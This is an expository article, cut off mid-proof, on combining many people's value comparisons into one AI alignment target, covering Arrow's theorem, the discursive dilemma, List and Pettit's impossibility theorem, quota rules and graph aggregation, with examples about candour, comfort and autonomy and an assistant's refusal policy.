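# Combining many people's value comparisons into one alignment target: impossibility theorems, manipulation and workable compromises

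## What does it mean to combine people's value comparisons?

Combining value comparisons means taking many people's judgments about which of two values is the wiser guide and deriving one collective result from them. AI developers need a single result because they usually train one model for a large public that disagrees about values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) calls this result an alignment target and defines it as a data structure that can be turned into an objective function, the quantity a model is trained to increase. The target can be a ranking of values, a graph, a scoring model fitted to people's choices or a written document, provided there is some way to score a model's behaviour against it.

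The mathematics comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In the 1780s, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet examined particular voting methods. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow instead started from properties that a method might need and asked which methods have all of them. He proved that no acceptable method has them all when there are three or more options, a result that set the agenda for the field (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews a younger branch of the field, which applies the same approach to yes-or-no judgments on connected statements.

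### Why developers collect comparisons

Nobody can write down in advance everything that a language model should and should not do, and much of what people know about good behaviour is tacit. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it. Comparing answers requires only recognition. Lambert gives a similar reason from practice in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

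Scores would also be hard to compare between people. If one person gives candour nine points out of ten and another gives comfort seven, we can't tell from the numbers whether the first person cares more or just scores generously. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's makes no sense, so he used only orderings. As a result, a comparison doesn't include how strongly the person holds it.

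Some developers and researchers ask people about their values directly, because preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options, while values are supposed to be what the person cares about underneath. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding the merely instrumental ones. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend wants a place that is open and allows an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value. A person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, having learned to choose by the wiser one, they no longer need the other there. The wiser value might clarify what really mattered about the other, or balance it against further concerns. Asking which value is wiser is narrower than asking which one someone likes best, and the answer depends on context, so a person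 can consider candour wiser than comfort in a clinic and the reverse at a funeral. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this approach with 500 Americans and called the resulting graph of values a moral graph.

Most developers ask about answers instead, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A labeller sees a prompt with two model-written answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces also record how much better it is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, though Lambert notes that the developers still reduced each rating to a binary choice before training on it. The developer then fits a reward model, which scores answers, so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The chosen answer need not be good,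 since the labeller only found it better than the alternative. Developers also get a growing share of these comparisons from AI models, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI comparisons behind the latest systems.

Standard RLHF treats labellers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth. This is reasonable when the disagreements are mistakes. Halpern and colleagues argue that when labellers hold different values, fitting the reward model becomes a form of preference aggregation that reduces conflicting judgments to one collective preference and settles trade-offs between values without anyone having stated how.

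### Values as points in a graph

A directed graph consists of a finite set of points and a set of edges, where each edge is an ordered pair of points, drawn as an arrow. In a value graph the points are values. An edge x→y states that y is wiser than x in some fixed context, so the arrow always points to the wiser value. Three properties of graphs matter most here:

- A graph is transitive if, whenever it contains x→y and y→z, it also contains x→z.
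- A graph is complete if any two different values have at least one edge between them.
- A graph is acyclic if no route along the arrows leads back to where it started.

A complete and acyclic graph is a strict ranking because it must be transitive. If it contains x→y and y→z, completeness requires an edge between x and z, and that edge must be x→z because z→x would close a cycle. But a graph doesn't have to be complete. Someone who accepts only the edge from comfort to candour, and has no view on any other value, has still submitted a valid graph.

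Suppose nine people rank three values that could guide how an AI model answers someone who has just received a painful diagnosis. Candour (A) means saying plainly what the diagnosis implies, comfort (B) means easing the person's distress, and autonomy (C) means letting the person decide what to ask and what to do next.

| Number of people | Ranking, wisest value first | Edges in each person's graph |
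| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A over B over C | B→A, C→B, C→A |
| 2 | B over C over A | C→B, A→C, A→B |
| 3 | C over A over B | A→C, B→A, B→C |

All nine graphs are complete, acyclic and transitive, so each person's comparisons are consistent. The full list of what each person reported is called a profile.

Endriss and Grandi (2016) set out the general theory of combining graphs in *Graph Aggregation*. Their preference arrows point from the better option to the worse, the reverse of the direction used here, but their results carry over because reversing every arrow preserves transitivity, completeness and acyclicity. They place graph aggregation between two better-known problems. Preference aggregation is more specific because it deals only with rankings, which are graphs with extra properties. Judgment aggregation is more general because it allows any propositions. In List's example, a court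 must judge whether a defendant was obliged not to do something, whether the defendant did it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. A value graph is also a set of yes-or-no judgments, but they all have the form "y is wiser than x".

Rankings can be translated mechanically into judgments. In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) take the statement "x is preferable to y" for every ordered pair of options, and count a set of these statements as consistent only if it meets the usual requirements on a strict ranking, such as transitivity. Theorems about judgments then apply to rankings as a special case. Leaving x→y out of a graph does not add y→x, so a group can decline to call comfort wiser than candour without calling candour wiser than comfort.

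### What one might ask of an aggregation rule

An aggregation rule is a function that assigns one collective graph to each possible profile. It must cover every profile because people choose the rule before they know what the participants think, which was Arrow's reason for the requirement. Three values allow six strict rankings, so nine people can produce 6⁹ = 10,077,696 different profiles of rankings, and the rule must assign a graph to each one.

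Arrow described his conditions on such rules as value judgments, and he accepted that meeting all of them is sometimes undesirable. It makes sense to treat the conditions that follow the same way, since each has advantages and drawbacks.

Independence is the condition most responsible for the impossibility results in later theorems. A rule is independent if its decision to accept an edge e depends only on N(e), the set of people who accept e. To decide whether candour is wiser than comfort, for example, the group looks at how each person compares those two values and ignores where they put autonomy. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) argues that such rules are easy to calculate and easy to justify to the public. A less obvious reason to want independence is that it is needed to prevent a form of manipulation. Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*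 that if a rule lacks independence, then in some profile some participant can pull the collective verdict on one issue towards their own view by misreporting their view on other issues.

The objection to independence is that it discards relevant information. Someone who accepts C→B and B→A has given a reason for C→A, but an independent rule cannot use it. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) gives the general criticism that deciding issue by issue disregards the logical relations among the issues. This objection seems strong for value graphs, because the purpose of drawing a graph is to show how the comparisons are connected.

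Unanimity requires the collective graph to contain every edge that everyone accepts. It is hard to see whom a target represents if it leaves out a comparison that all participants made. But people can agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose three people all hold that autonomy is wiser than comfort, each for a reason the other two reject. If the group votes on the reasons and accepts only conclusions that follow from the winning ones, each reason loses two to one, and the group drops an edge that everyone accepted. It is debatable whether the group has made a mistake, but requiring unanimity restricts such reason-based methods, and List notes that for some sets of propositions it brings back the impossibility these methods were meant to avoid.

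Groundedness requires that the collective graph contain only edges that at least one person accepts. Every comparison in the target can then be traced to a participant. But groundedness can prevent a group from making the graph transitive. In an example from Endriss and Grandi, one person submits only x→y and another submits only y→z. Each graph is trivially transitive, but the combined graph is not, because it lacks x→z. To make it transitive while keeping both edges, the group would have to add x→z, which groundedness forbids because nobody submitted it.

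Anonymity means that swapping any two participants' reports leaves the result unchanged, so everyone counts equally. This condition is needed to rule out dictatorships, rules that always copy one fixed person's graph, because they satisfy every other condition discussed here. One objection is that anonymity gives a nurse who has sat through hundreds of these conversations the same weight as someone who has never thought about them. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that egalitarian mechanisms such as voting cannot use expert knowledge and regress towards average opinion. However, they do not want developers to pick the experts beforehand, because that would keep new expertise from being recognised.

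Neutrality is the corresponding requirement for edges. If the same people accept two edges, the rule accepts both or neither. This prevents a developer from favouring a value by making edges that point to it easier to accept. But a developer can have honest reasons to treat edges differently. Many bodies require more support for a constitutional amendment than for an ordinary law, as Dietrich and List observe in their work on quota rules. A developer might likewise want more than a bare majority before accepting that comfort is wiser than candour, because a model acting on this edge could keep facts from a patient.

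Under monotonicity, extra support for an accepted edge never causes its rejection. Without it, people could cause an edge's rejection by endorsing it. This requirement is hard to dispute for yes-or-no judgments, but more doubtful when people report numbers. Dietrich and List's 2026 paper uses a numerical version, which requires the collective value to stay the same when one more person adopts it. Averaging violates this requirement. If half the group reports 10 and the other half 20, the average is 15. If someone then moves from 10 to 15, the average rises above 15. Dietrich and List ask whether that is enough to rule out averaging, which many people find natural on other grounds.

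Collective rationality guarantees that if every individual graph has a chosen property, the collective graph has it too. Some properties are easy to guarantee. For example, if nobody thinks a value is wiser than itself, any grounded rule keeps such loops out of the collective graph. Other properties matter more because the target has to guide behaviour. A model that is supposed to act on the wisest value gets no guidance from a graph in which every value has a wiser one. List argues more generally that inconsistent judgments cannot guide action. He adds, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, that consistency allows people to contest or justify a collective decision.

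List thinks the case for consistency is stronger than the case for completeness, which the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has criticised as "strong and unnatural". A group split almost evenly between candour and comfort may have no collective view, and may not need one.

### Majority, union, intersection and quota rules

The simplest aggregation rules count how many people accept each edge. The majority rule accepts an edge when more than half of the people do, the intersection rule only when everyone does, and the union rule when at least one person does. All three are quota rules, which give each edge e a number q(e) between 0 and n + 1, where n is the number of people, and accept e when at least q(e) people accept it. For the nine people in the example, every edge has a quota of five under the majority rule, nine under the intersection rule, and one under the union rule. People's reports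 have no effect at the extremes, since a quota of zero always accepts the edge and a quota of ten never does.

Quota rules are exactly the rules that are anonymous, monotonic and independent. Dietrich and List proved the original result for judgments in 2007, and Endriss and Grandi adapted it to graphs. It is easy to check that every quota rule satisfies the three conditions, since it only ever counts the supporters of the edge in question, and more supporters can only help. The converse takes three steps:

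1. By independence, whether the group accepts e depends only on the set N(e).
2. By anonymity, it depends only on how many people N(e) contains, because reshuffling the participants can turn any set of supporters into any other set of the same size.
3. By monotonicity, if k supporters are enough, then k + 1 are enough. So there is a smallest sufficient number, and that number is the quota q(e). If no number of supporters is ever enough, the quota is n + 1.

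The argument allows different edges to have different quotas. Adding neutrality requires all edges to have the same quota, and adding unanimity and groundedness rules out the two degenerate quotas. For nine people, this leaves exactly nine rules, one for each quota from one to nine.

Anyone who wants all six of these conditions therefore has only the quota left to choose. With a quota of four or less, the collective graph can contain an edge and its reverse, for example ranking candour as wiser than comfort and comfort as wiser than candour. With a quota of six or more, it can leave a pair of values with no edge, even when every participant has compared them. A quota of five avoids both problems when everyone submits a strict ranking, because exactly one of the two opposite edges then has at least five supporters.

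## How can consistent people add up to an inconsistent group?

With a quota of five, the nine people's collective graph is complete, but it is not a ranking. Candour (A) beats comfort (B) by 7 to 2, with the votes of the groups of four and three. Comfort beats autonomy (C) by 6 to 3, with the votes of the groups of four and two. Autonomy beats candour by 5 to 4, with the votes of the groups of two and three. The majority graph therefore consists of B→A, C→B and A→C. These arrows lead from comfort to candour, then to autonomy, and then back to comfort, so the group has no wisest value even though each of its members can name one.

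Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. According to Mongin's *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* (2012), Condorcet treated them as a problem of logic, in which the propositions that the majority accepts form an "inconsistent system". The French scholar Guilbaud took up this reading in 1952, but the current theory grew out of a puzzle about courts.

### The doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma

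The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied courts with several judges. In their best-known example, a plaintiff sues for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant must pay damages if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Must the defendant pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
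| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three judges apply the law correctly. If the court votes directly on the case, the defendant wins by two to one. If the court votes on the two issues and then applies the law to the results, the plaintiff wins. Kornhauser and Sager called this clash the doctrinal paradox. Later writers usually date it to their 1986 paper, but Mongin traces the paradox to a 1992 article by Kornhauser and the example to a 1993 paper by both. List mentions a similar example that Vacca published in Italy in 1921.

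The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the problem can arise outside law, in any group that has to answer connected questions, and he called the general version the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so a two-to-one majority accepts each point, but all three employees reject the sacrifice.

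The questions can come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. The earlier votes constrain that decision, whatever the members think by then.

Mongin insists that the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma are distinct problems. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods of reaching a verdict, and stating it requires separating the issues from the case they are supposed to settle. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within a single set of accepted propositions, all of which have the same standing. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) finds the dilemma in the court example by adding the law itself as a fourth proposition, which all three judges accept. The court then accepts that the contract was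 valid, that the defendant broke it and that these facts together create liability, but denies that the defendant is liable.

Mongin grants that this move made a general theory possible, but objects that it loses the structure of legal reasoning. Judges might not vote on the law the way they vote on the facts, and a legal doctrine might be a command or a rule, which is neither true nor false.

### An AI assistant and a risky request

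The dilemma applies easily to AI. Suppose three people help set an AI assistant's policy, and a user asks it for a five-day fasting plan. The three vote on the propositions "this request risks injury", "if it risks injury, refuse" and "refuse".

| | This request risks injury | If it risks injury, refuse | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | True | True | True |
| Person 2 | True | False | False |
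| Person 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Person 1 thinks the request is dangerous and should be refused. Person 2 also thinks it is dangerous but believes adults may take such risks. Person 3 would refuse a dangerous request but thinks this one is safe. All three are consistent. But majorities agree that the request is dangerous and that dangerous requests should be refused, while a majority rejects the conclusion that this request should be refused. If the developer wrote the first two verdicts into a policy document and used the third as a training example, it would train the model to break the policy.

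The example uses the "if" of classical logic, where "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Person 3 denies that there is a risk, and so automatically accepts the conditional. In ordinary speech, "if it risks injury, refuse" sounds more like a standing rule, so Mongin's doubt about legal doctrines applies here too. The contradiction remains on either reading, because the group accepts the rule and accepts that there is a risk, but rejects refusal.

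The cycle among the nine people is the same failure. We can see this by writing each comparison as a proposition and counting transitivity as part of the logic, so that "A over C" follows from "A over B" and "B over C".

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 people | True | True | True |
| 3 people | True | False | False |
| 2 people | False | True | False |
| Majority | True (7 of 9) | True (6 of 9) | False (4 of 9) |

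The pattern of true and false is the same as in the fasting case. In both tables, a majority accepts each of the two premises, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This can happen because the majorities only partly overlap. Seven people rank A over B and six rank B over C, but only four do both.

### List and Pettit's theorem

One might hope that some cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a large class of rules cannot. Their theorem concerns the agenda, which is the set of propositions that the group has to judge. They use three standards of rationality:

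- A set of judgments is complete if, for each proposition on the agenda, it contains the proposition or its negation.
- It is consistent if it never contains both.
- It is deductively closed if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from its members.

This notion of consistency is weak because it only forbids a set from containing both a proposition and its negation. The set of "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q" therefore counts as consistent. Requiring deductive closure as well rules it out, since a closed set containing "P" and "if P then Q" must also contain "Q", the negation of which is already in the set.

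The theorem is as follows. Suppose that a group has at least two members, and that its agenda contains two different atomic propositions P and Q (propositions without logical parts), their conjunction "P and Q", and the negation of each. Then no aggregation rule whose results are always complete, consistent and deductively closed satisfies all three of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every profile in which each person's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
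- Anonymity: everyone counts equally.
- Systematicity: the rule is both independent and neutral, so the same sets of supporters are enough for every proposition.

The proof needs only one profile, which for three people looks like this:

| | P | Q | P and Q | Not both P and Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
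| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

1. By systematicity and anonymity, the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the number of its supporters, and the same numbers are sufficient for every proposition. "P", "Q" and "not both" have two supporters each, so the group accepts all three or none of them.
2. Suppose it accepts all three. "P and Q" follows from "P" and "Q", so by deductive closure the group accepts that as well. It has now accepted both "P and Q" and its negation, which violates consistency.
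3. Suppose it accepts none of them. Since it does not accept "not both", completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But "P" follows from that, so by deductive closure the group must accept "P", which it does not.

For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add people in pairs. One member of each pair accepts "P", "Q" and "P and Q", while the other rejects all three and so accepts "not both". Each pair adds one supporter to every column, so the counts for "P", "Q" and "not both" remain equal and the same argument applies. In an even group, the same construction gives "P and Q" and its negation equally many supporters. The group must then accept both statements or none, and neither outcome is allowed.

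The proof doesn't depend on majorities, so it covers any rule based on the number of supporters, including a two-thirds rule and a unanimity rule. It also works in the fasting case, where "this request risks injury", "if it risks injury, refuse" and "do not refuse" have two supporters each. It doesn't work with the nine people's profile, because the counts there differ (7, 6 and 5). But if three people held each of the three rankings, every edge in the cycle would have six supporters. A rule would then produce the cycle if it accepted all the edges, and the same cycle in reverse if it rejected them all.

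The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that groups usually contradict themselves. Many profiles cause no trouble under majority voting, but a developer who has to choose the rule before seeing the reports can't count on getting one of them.

Of the three conditions, systematicity is the easiest to attack. List and Pettit call it "undeniably a demanding condition". Mongin goes further, saying that its only defence is technical convenience because it ignores what the propositions mean. Weakening anonymity helps very little. Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006 that, on the same agenda, the only rules left are dictatorships if systematicity is kept.

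### Which agendas force a dictatorship?

Later work dropped neutrality, kept independence, and identified exactly which agendas make aggregation impossible. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls this result the canonical theorem. Its best-known form, due to Dokow and Holzman, covers rules with a universal domain whose results are complete and consistent in the full logical sense. If the agenda is path-connected and even-number-negatable, every such rule that satisfies independence and unanimity is a dictatorship. If the agenda lacks either property and the group has at least three members, some non-dictatorial rule meets all the conditions.

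Both properties depend on minimally inconsistent sets, which are sets of propositions that can't all be true together but become consistent if any one is removed. "This request risks injury", "if it risks injury, refuse" and "do not refuse" form such a set. So do the three comparisons in a preference cycle, since any two of them fit into a ranking.

An agenda is even-number-negatable if it has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates an even number of its members. The cycle meets this condition because reversing two of its three comparisons produces a ranking. Nearly all agendas of interest do too. The exceptions are those whose only logical connectives are "not" and "if and only if", such as the agenda made up of "this request is risky", "refuse", "refuse if and only if the request is risky" and their negations.

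On that last agenda, a group with an odd number of members can satisfy even List and Pettit's conditions by accepting a proposition whenever an odd number of members accept it. This parity rule treats all people and all propositions alike, and its results are always complete and consistent. But it is an absurd way to make decisions, because one extra supporter can cause the group to drop a proposition. Requiring monotonicity, which means that extra support never counts against a proposition, rules out the parity rule, and path-connectedness alone then forces a dictatorship.

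Path-connectedness is about how far support for one proposition can spread. A proposition p conditionally entails q if p implies q with the help of other propositions on the agenda, provided that these are consistent with p and also with the negation of q. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of such steps leads from any proposition to any other. Rankings of three values have this property. One can even get from "A over B" to its opposite in three steps:

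1. "A over B" implies "A over C", given "B over C".
2. "A over C" implies "B over C", given "B over A".
3. "B over C" implies "B over A", given "C over A".

The side assumptions change from step to step, so nobody has to believe all of them at once. The chain matters because a coalition that wins on one proposition also wins on the next. Suppose a set of people S is a winning coalition for "A over B", meaning that the group accepts this proposition when exactly the members of S do. Now suppose everyone accepts "B over C", the members of S accept "A over B" and "A over C", and everyone else rejects both. The group accepts "B over C" by unanimity and "A over B" because S wins. To be consistent, it must then accept "A over C", which only the members of S accept. By independence, the group accepts "A over C" in every profile where exactly the members of S do, so S is a winning coalition for that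 proposition too.

List's sketch of the full proof builds on this step:

1. On a path-connected agenda, the same coalitions win on every proposition, because winning spreads from each proposition to all the others.
2. Adding people to a winning coalition leaves it winning. This is where the proof uses even-number negatability, or monotonicity in its place.
3. If S and T are winning coalitions, so is the set of people who belong to both. Take three members p, q and r of a minimally inconsistent set and let everyone accept the rest of the set. People in both coalitions accept p and q but not r, people only in S accept p and r but not q, and everyone else accepts q and r but not p. The supporters of p are exactly S, and the supporters of q include all of T, so the group accepts p and q. It must therefore reject r, and the only people who reject r are those in both coalitions.
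4. Repeating step 3 shows that the people who belong to every winning coalition form a winning coalition themselves. It has at least one member, because by unanimity the group never accepts what everyone rejects. Call this person i. If some set containing i did not win, then by completeness everyone outside that set would form a winning coalition without i, which is impossible. So the group accepts a proposition exactly when i does.

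The profile in step 3 is the discursive dilemma again, with coalitions in place of the three judges.

List describes the trade-off between the conditions imposed on the rule and those the agenda must meet. An agenda is non-simple if it has a minimally inconsistent set with three or more members. All four results assume a universal domain and complete, consistent group judgments.

| Further conditions on the rule | Agendas that leave only the rules on the right | Remaining rules |
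| --- | --- | --- |
| Systematicity | Non-simple and even-number-negatable | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
| Systematicity, monotonicity | Non-simple | Dictatorships |
| Independence, unanimity | Path-connected and even-number-negatable | Dictatorships |
| Independence, unanimity, monotonicity | Path-connected | Dictatorships |

An inverse dictatorship always adopts the opposite of one fixed person's judgments.

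The fasting case shows how much the choice of row matters. Its agenda is non-simple and even-number-negatable, so no acceptable rule satisfies systematicity. But the agenda is not path-connected, so some acceptable rules satisfy independence and unanimity. For example, the group could accept "this request risks injury" only if everyone does, and accept each of the other two propositions if at least one person does. This rule is anonymous and monotonic, and its results are always consistent.

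Still, I doubt many developers would want it.

 

With the three people above, the rule makes the assistant refuse because of person 1's judgment alone, even though the group does not accept that the request is risky. Mongin's 2012 survey reports a theorem by Nehring and Puppe that explains why such rules tend to disappoint. The theorem applies to agendas that, like this one, include every atomic proposition used in their compound propositions. If a rule on such an agenda is independent and monotonic and can produce every rational set of judgments, then someone has a veto over some proposition.

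The canonical theorem applies to only one of Mongin's two court problems, the one in which the judges vote on the law along with everything else, because that agenda has both properties. If the law is fixed and the judges vote only on validity and breach, majority voting cannot produce a contradiction, since any combination of answers to those two questions is possible.

If everyone's views are consistent, majority voting gives a consistent result on any simple agenda, meaning one where every minimally inconsistent set has at most two members. If majorities accepted two incompatible propositions, at least one person would have to accept both, and that person's views would be inconsistent. When a minimally inconsistent set has three or more members, consistent people can produce an inconsistent majority view. This happens if each third of the group rejects a different one of three propositions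 in the set and accepts all the others. Each person is then consistent, but at least two thirds of the group accepts every proposition in the set.

A group can vote on a single comparison between two values, or on any list of unrelated questions, without contradicting itself. The same is true of some connected questions. For example, "refuse if the chance of injury exceeds 1%" implies "refuse if it exceeds 10%", and a group can vote consistently on any number of such thresholds. Value graphs are also safe if every possible graph is acceptable, because then no edge has consequences for another. Contradictions become possible when three or more values have to form a ranking.

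### Numerical estimates and modal judgments

Two papers from 2026 extend these results beyond yes-or-no judgments about facts. Dietrich and List allow each issue to take many possible values. In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
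| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures satisfy the equation, but the collective figures do not. The median productivity and median workforce imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, 144 billion below the median estimate of GDP. The averages imply 3,090 billion, about 74 billion above the average estimate.

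Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for problems in which some combination of values for three or more issues is impossible although every smaller part of it is possible. The median figures are such a combination, since any two of them are compatible. For these problems, no aggregation rule with a universal domain and consistent results satisfies anonymity, independence, the numerical version of monotonicity and pairwise neutrality. Pairwise neutrality covers groups that split into two camps, each with its own full set of estimates. If the group result matches one camp's estimates, it must also match that camp's new estimates when the two camps trade.

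Earlier theorems about many-valued issues applied only when the issues were connected in highly structured ways, whereas this one covers most cases in which one quantity depends on two others. Dietrich and List regard independence and monotonicity as the most contestable conditions. Independence, for example, oddly requires the group to ignore the experts' views on productivity and employment when estimating GDP.

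How much a group loses by giving up a condition depends on the equation. Averaging fails in the example because the equation multiplies two quantities. If the third quantity were the sum of the other two, the averages would always add up, and the group would give up only the numerical version of monotonicity. This could matter to a developer who collects ratings of several qualities together with an overall score, because averages stay consistent if the overall score is a weighted sum, but not in general if it is a product.

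In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) ask what happens when people judge only what must or may be the case. Modal logic contains ordinary logic, so the question is interesting only if nobody votes on plain facts. In modal logic, "must p" is true in a situation if p holds in every situation accessible from it, and "may p" is true if p holds in at least one.

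The smallest case of the theorem has four situations in a ring, numbered 0 to 3, each with access only to the next. A separate starting situation has access to 0 and 1. Judged from the starting situation, "must p" means that p holds in 0 and 1. Each additional "must" moves one step along the ring, so "must must p" means that p holds in 1 and 2, and "must must must p" means that p holds in 2 and 3. Anyone who accepts the first and third claims is therefore committed to p holding in all four situations, and so has to accept the second.

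Suppose one person thinks p holds in all four situations, another thinks it holds only in 0 and 1, and a third thinks it holds only in 2 and 3. Majorities accept "must p" and "must must must p" but reject "must must p", just as in the court.

Nagai and Ono consider the agenda of all such repeated "must" judgments. They prove that a rule must be a dictatorship if it satisfies unanimity, treats acceptance and rejection symmetrically, and always gives complete and consistent results. The symmetry condition is stronger than independence. They prove the same result for certain larger rings, and for a second family of rings with judgments that alternate "must" and "may".

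These are special structures, and a survey is unlikely to ask people whether something is necessarily necessary. If the agenda contains only "must p" and "may p", the first implies the second, so majority voting gives a consistent result.

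## What does Arrow's theorem say about graphs of values?

If a rule settles each comparison separately, respects unanimous views and always produces a ranking of three or more options, then one person decides the result. Arrow proved this for rankings that may contain ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his conditions in their now standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule can handle every combination of individual rankings.
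- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares.

No rule for a finite group meets all five conditions. Arrow's dictator determines how the group ranks two options only when the dictator strictly prefers one of them, so other people's views can still matter when the dictator is indifferent.

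In Endriss and Grandi's version of the theorem for graphs, a rule for combining strict rankings of three or more values must be a dictatorship if it is unanimous, grounded and independent, and always turns transitive and complete graphs into a transitive and complete graph. For rankings with ties, an edge has to mean "at least as wise as", and two opposite edges represent a tie.

Independence is slightly stricter in the graph version than in Arrow's. Suppose five of nine people think candour is wiser than comfort. A developer might want to accept this edge if the other four have no view, but not if they hold the opposite view. Arrow's condition allows this because the group's decision can depend on both edges between two values. The graph version forbids it because the decision on an edge can depend only on who supports that edge, and the same five people support it in both cases. The difference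 disappears when everyone submits a strict ranking, since anyone who doesn't accept an edge then accepts its reverse.

Mongin reports one defence of independence, which is that it stops whoever draws up the list of questions from changing the verdict on candour and comfort by adding or removing autonomy. But "irrelevant" is a misleading name for what the condition excludes. The political theorist Gerry Mackie points out that independence forbids using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election, although Nader was on the ballot.

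### Three features of a graph property

Endriss and Grandi asked which other properties lead to the same result as transitivity and completeness. They identified three features that a property can have.

A property is contagious if accepting one edge can force a graph to accept a neighbouring edge, and if such links exist all over the graph. For example, a transitive graph that already contains B→A (candour is wiser than comfort) can't accept C→B (comfort is wiser than autonomy) without also accepting C→A. In the exact definition, a property passes from edge e to edge f if one can fix some other edges as present or absent so that every graph with the property that contains e also contains f, while it remains possible to have both edges or neither. The property is contagious if at least one of these patterns holds for all triples of different values x, y and z:

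- It passes from x→y to y→z.
- It passes from x→y to z→x.
- It passes from x→y to both x→z and z→y.

A property is implicative if two edges can together force a third, again possibly after other edges are fixed. The property must still allow each of these combinations: none of the three edges, either forcing edge alone, one particular forcing edge with the third, and all three. One such triple anywhere in the graph is enough. Transitivity is implicative because C→B and B→A together require C→A.

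A property is disjunctive if, possibly after fixing some other edges, there are two edges such that every graph with the property must contain at least one of them, and such a graph can contain either one without the other. Completeness is an example, since a complete graph must contain A→B or B→A.

Endriss and Grandi classify twelve common properties in this way:

| Property | Requirement | Contagious | Implicative | Disjunctive |
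| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexivity | Every value has an edge to itself | No | No | No |
| Irreflexivity | No value has an edge to itself | No | No | No |
| Symmetry | x→y requires y→x | No | No | No |
| Antisymmetry | Two different values never have edges both ways | No | No | No |
| Right Euclidean | x→y and x→z require y→z | Yes | Yes | No |
| Left Euclidean | x→y and z→y require z→x | Yes | Yes | No |
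| Transitivity | x→y and y→z require x→z | Yes | Yes | No |
| Negative transitivity | x→y requires x→z or z→y | Yes | No | Yes |
| Connectedness | x→y and x→z require y→z or z→y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Any two different values have an edge | No | No | Yes |
| Nontriviality | There is at least one edge | No | No | Yes |
| Seriality | Every value has an edge leading away from it | No | No | Yes |

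Completeness causes problems when combined with transitivity, because together they have all three features. It causes none by itself. Majority voting in a group with an odd number of members always preserves completeness, because at least one of two opposite edges must have a majority.

### The Oligarchy and Dictatorship Theorems

Both theorems concern three or more values and rules that are unanimous, grounded and independent.

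- Oligarchy Theorem: if such a rule is collectively rational with respect to a property that is contagious and implicative, it is an oligarchy.
- Dictatorship Theorem: if the property is also disjunctive, the rule is a dictatorship.

An oligarchy accepts exactly the edges on which every member of some fixed subgroup agrees. The conclusions don't cover loops (edges from a value to itself), but value graphs have none. If the rule is also neutral, the conclusions hold even if the property isn't contagious.

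The proof is easiest to follow if we assume transitivity and completeness and use the three values from the running example. Everyone submits a strict ranking, so the proof works with either version of independence.

By independence, each edge has its own list of winning coalitions. Every list includes the whole group, by unanimity, and excludes the empty coalition, by groundedness.

**The same coalitions win on every edge.** Winning spreads between edges as it did between propositions. If a coalition S wins on C→B, let its members rank A over B over C and everyone else C over A over B. The group accepts C→B and, by unanimity, B→A. By transitivity it must then accept C→A, which only the members of S accept, so S wins there too. Repeating the argument leads through all six edges and back to the start:

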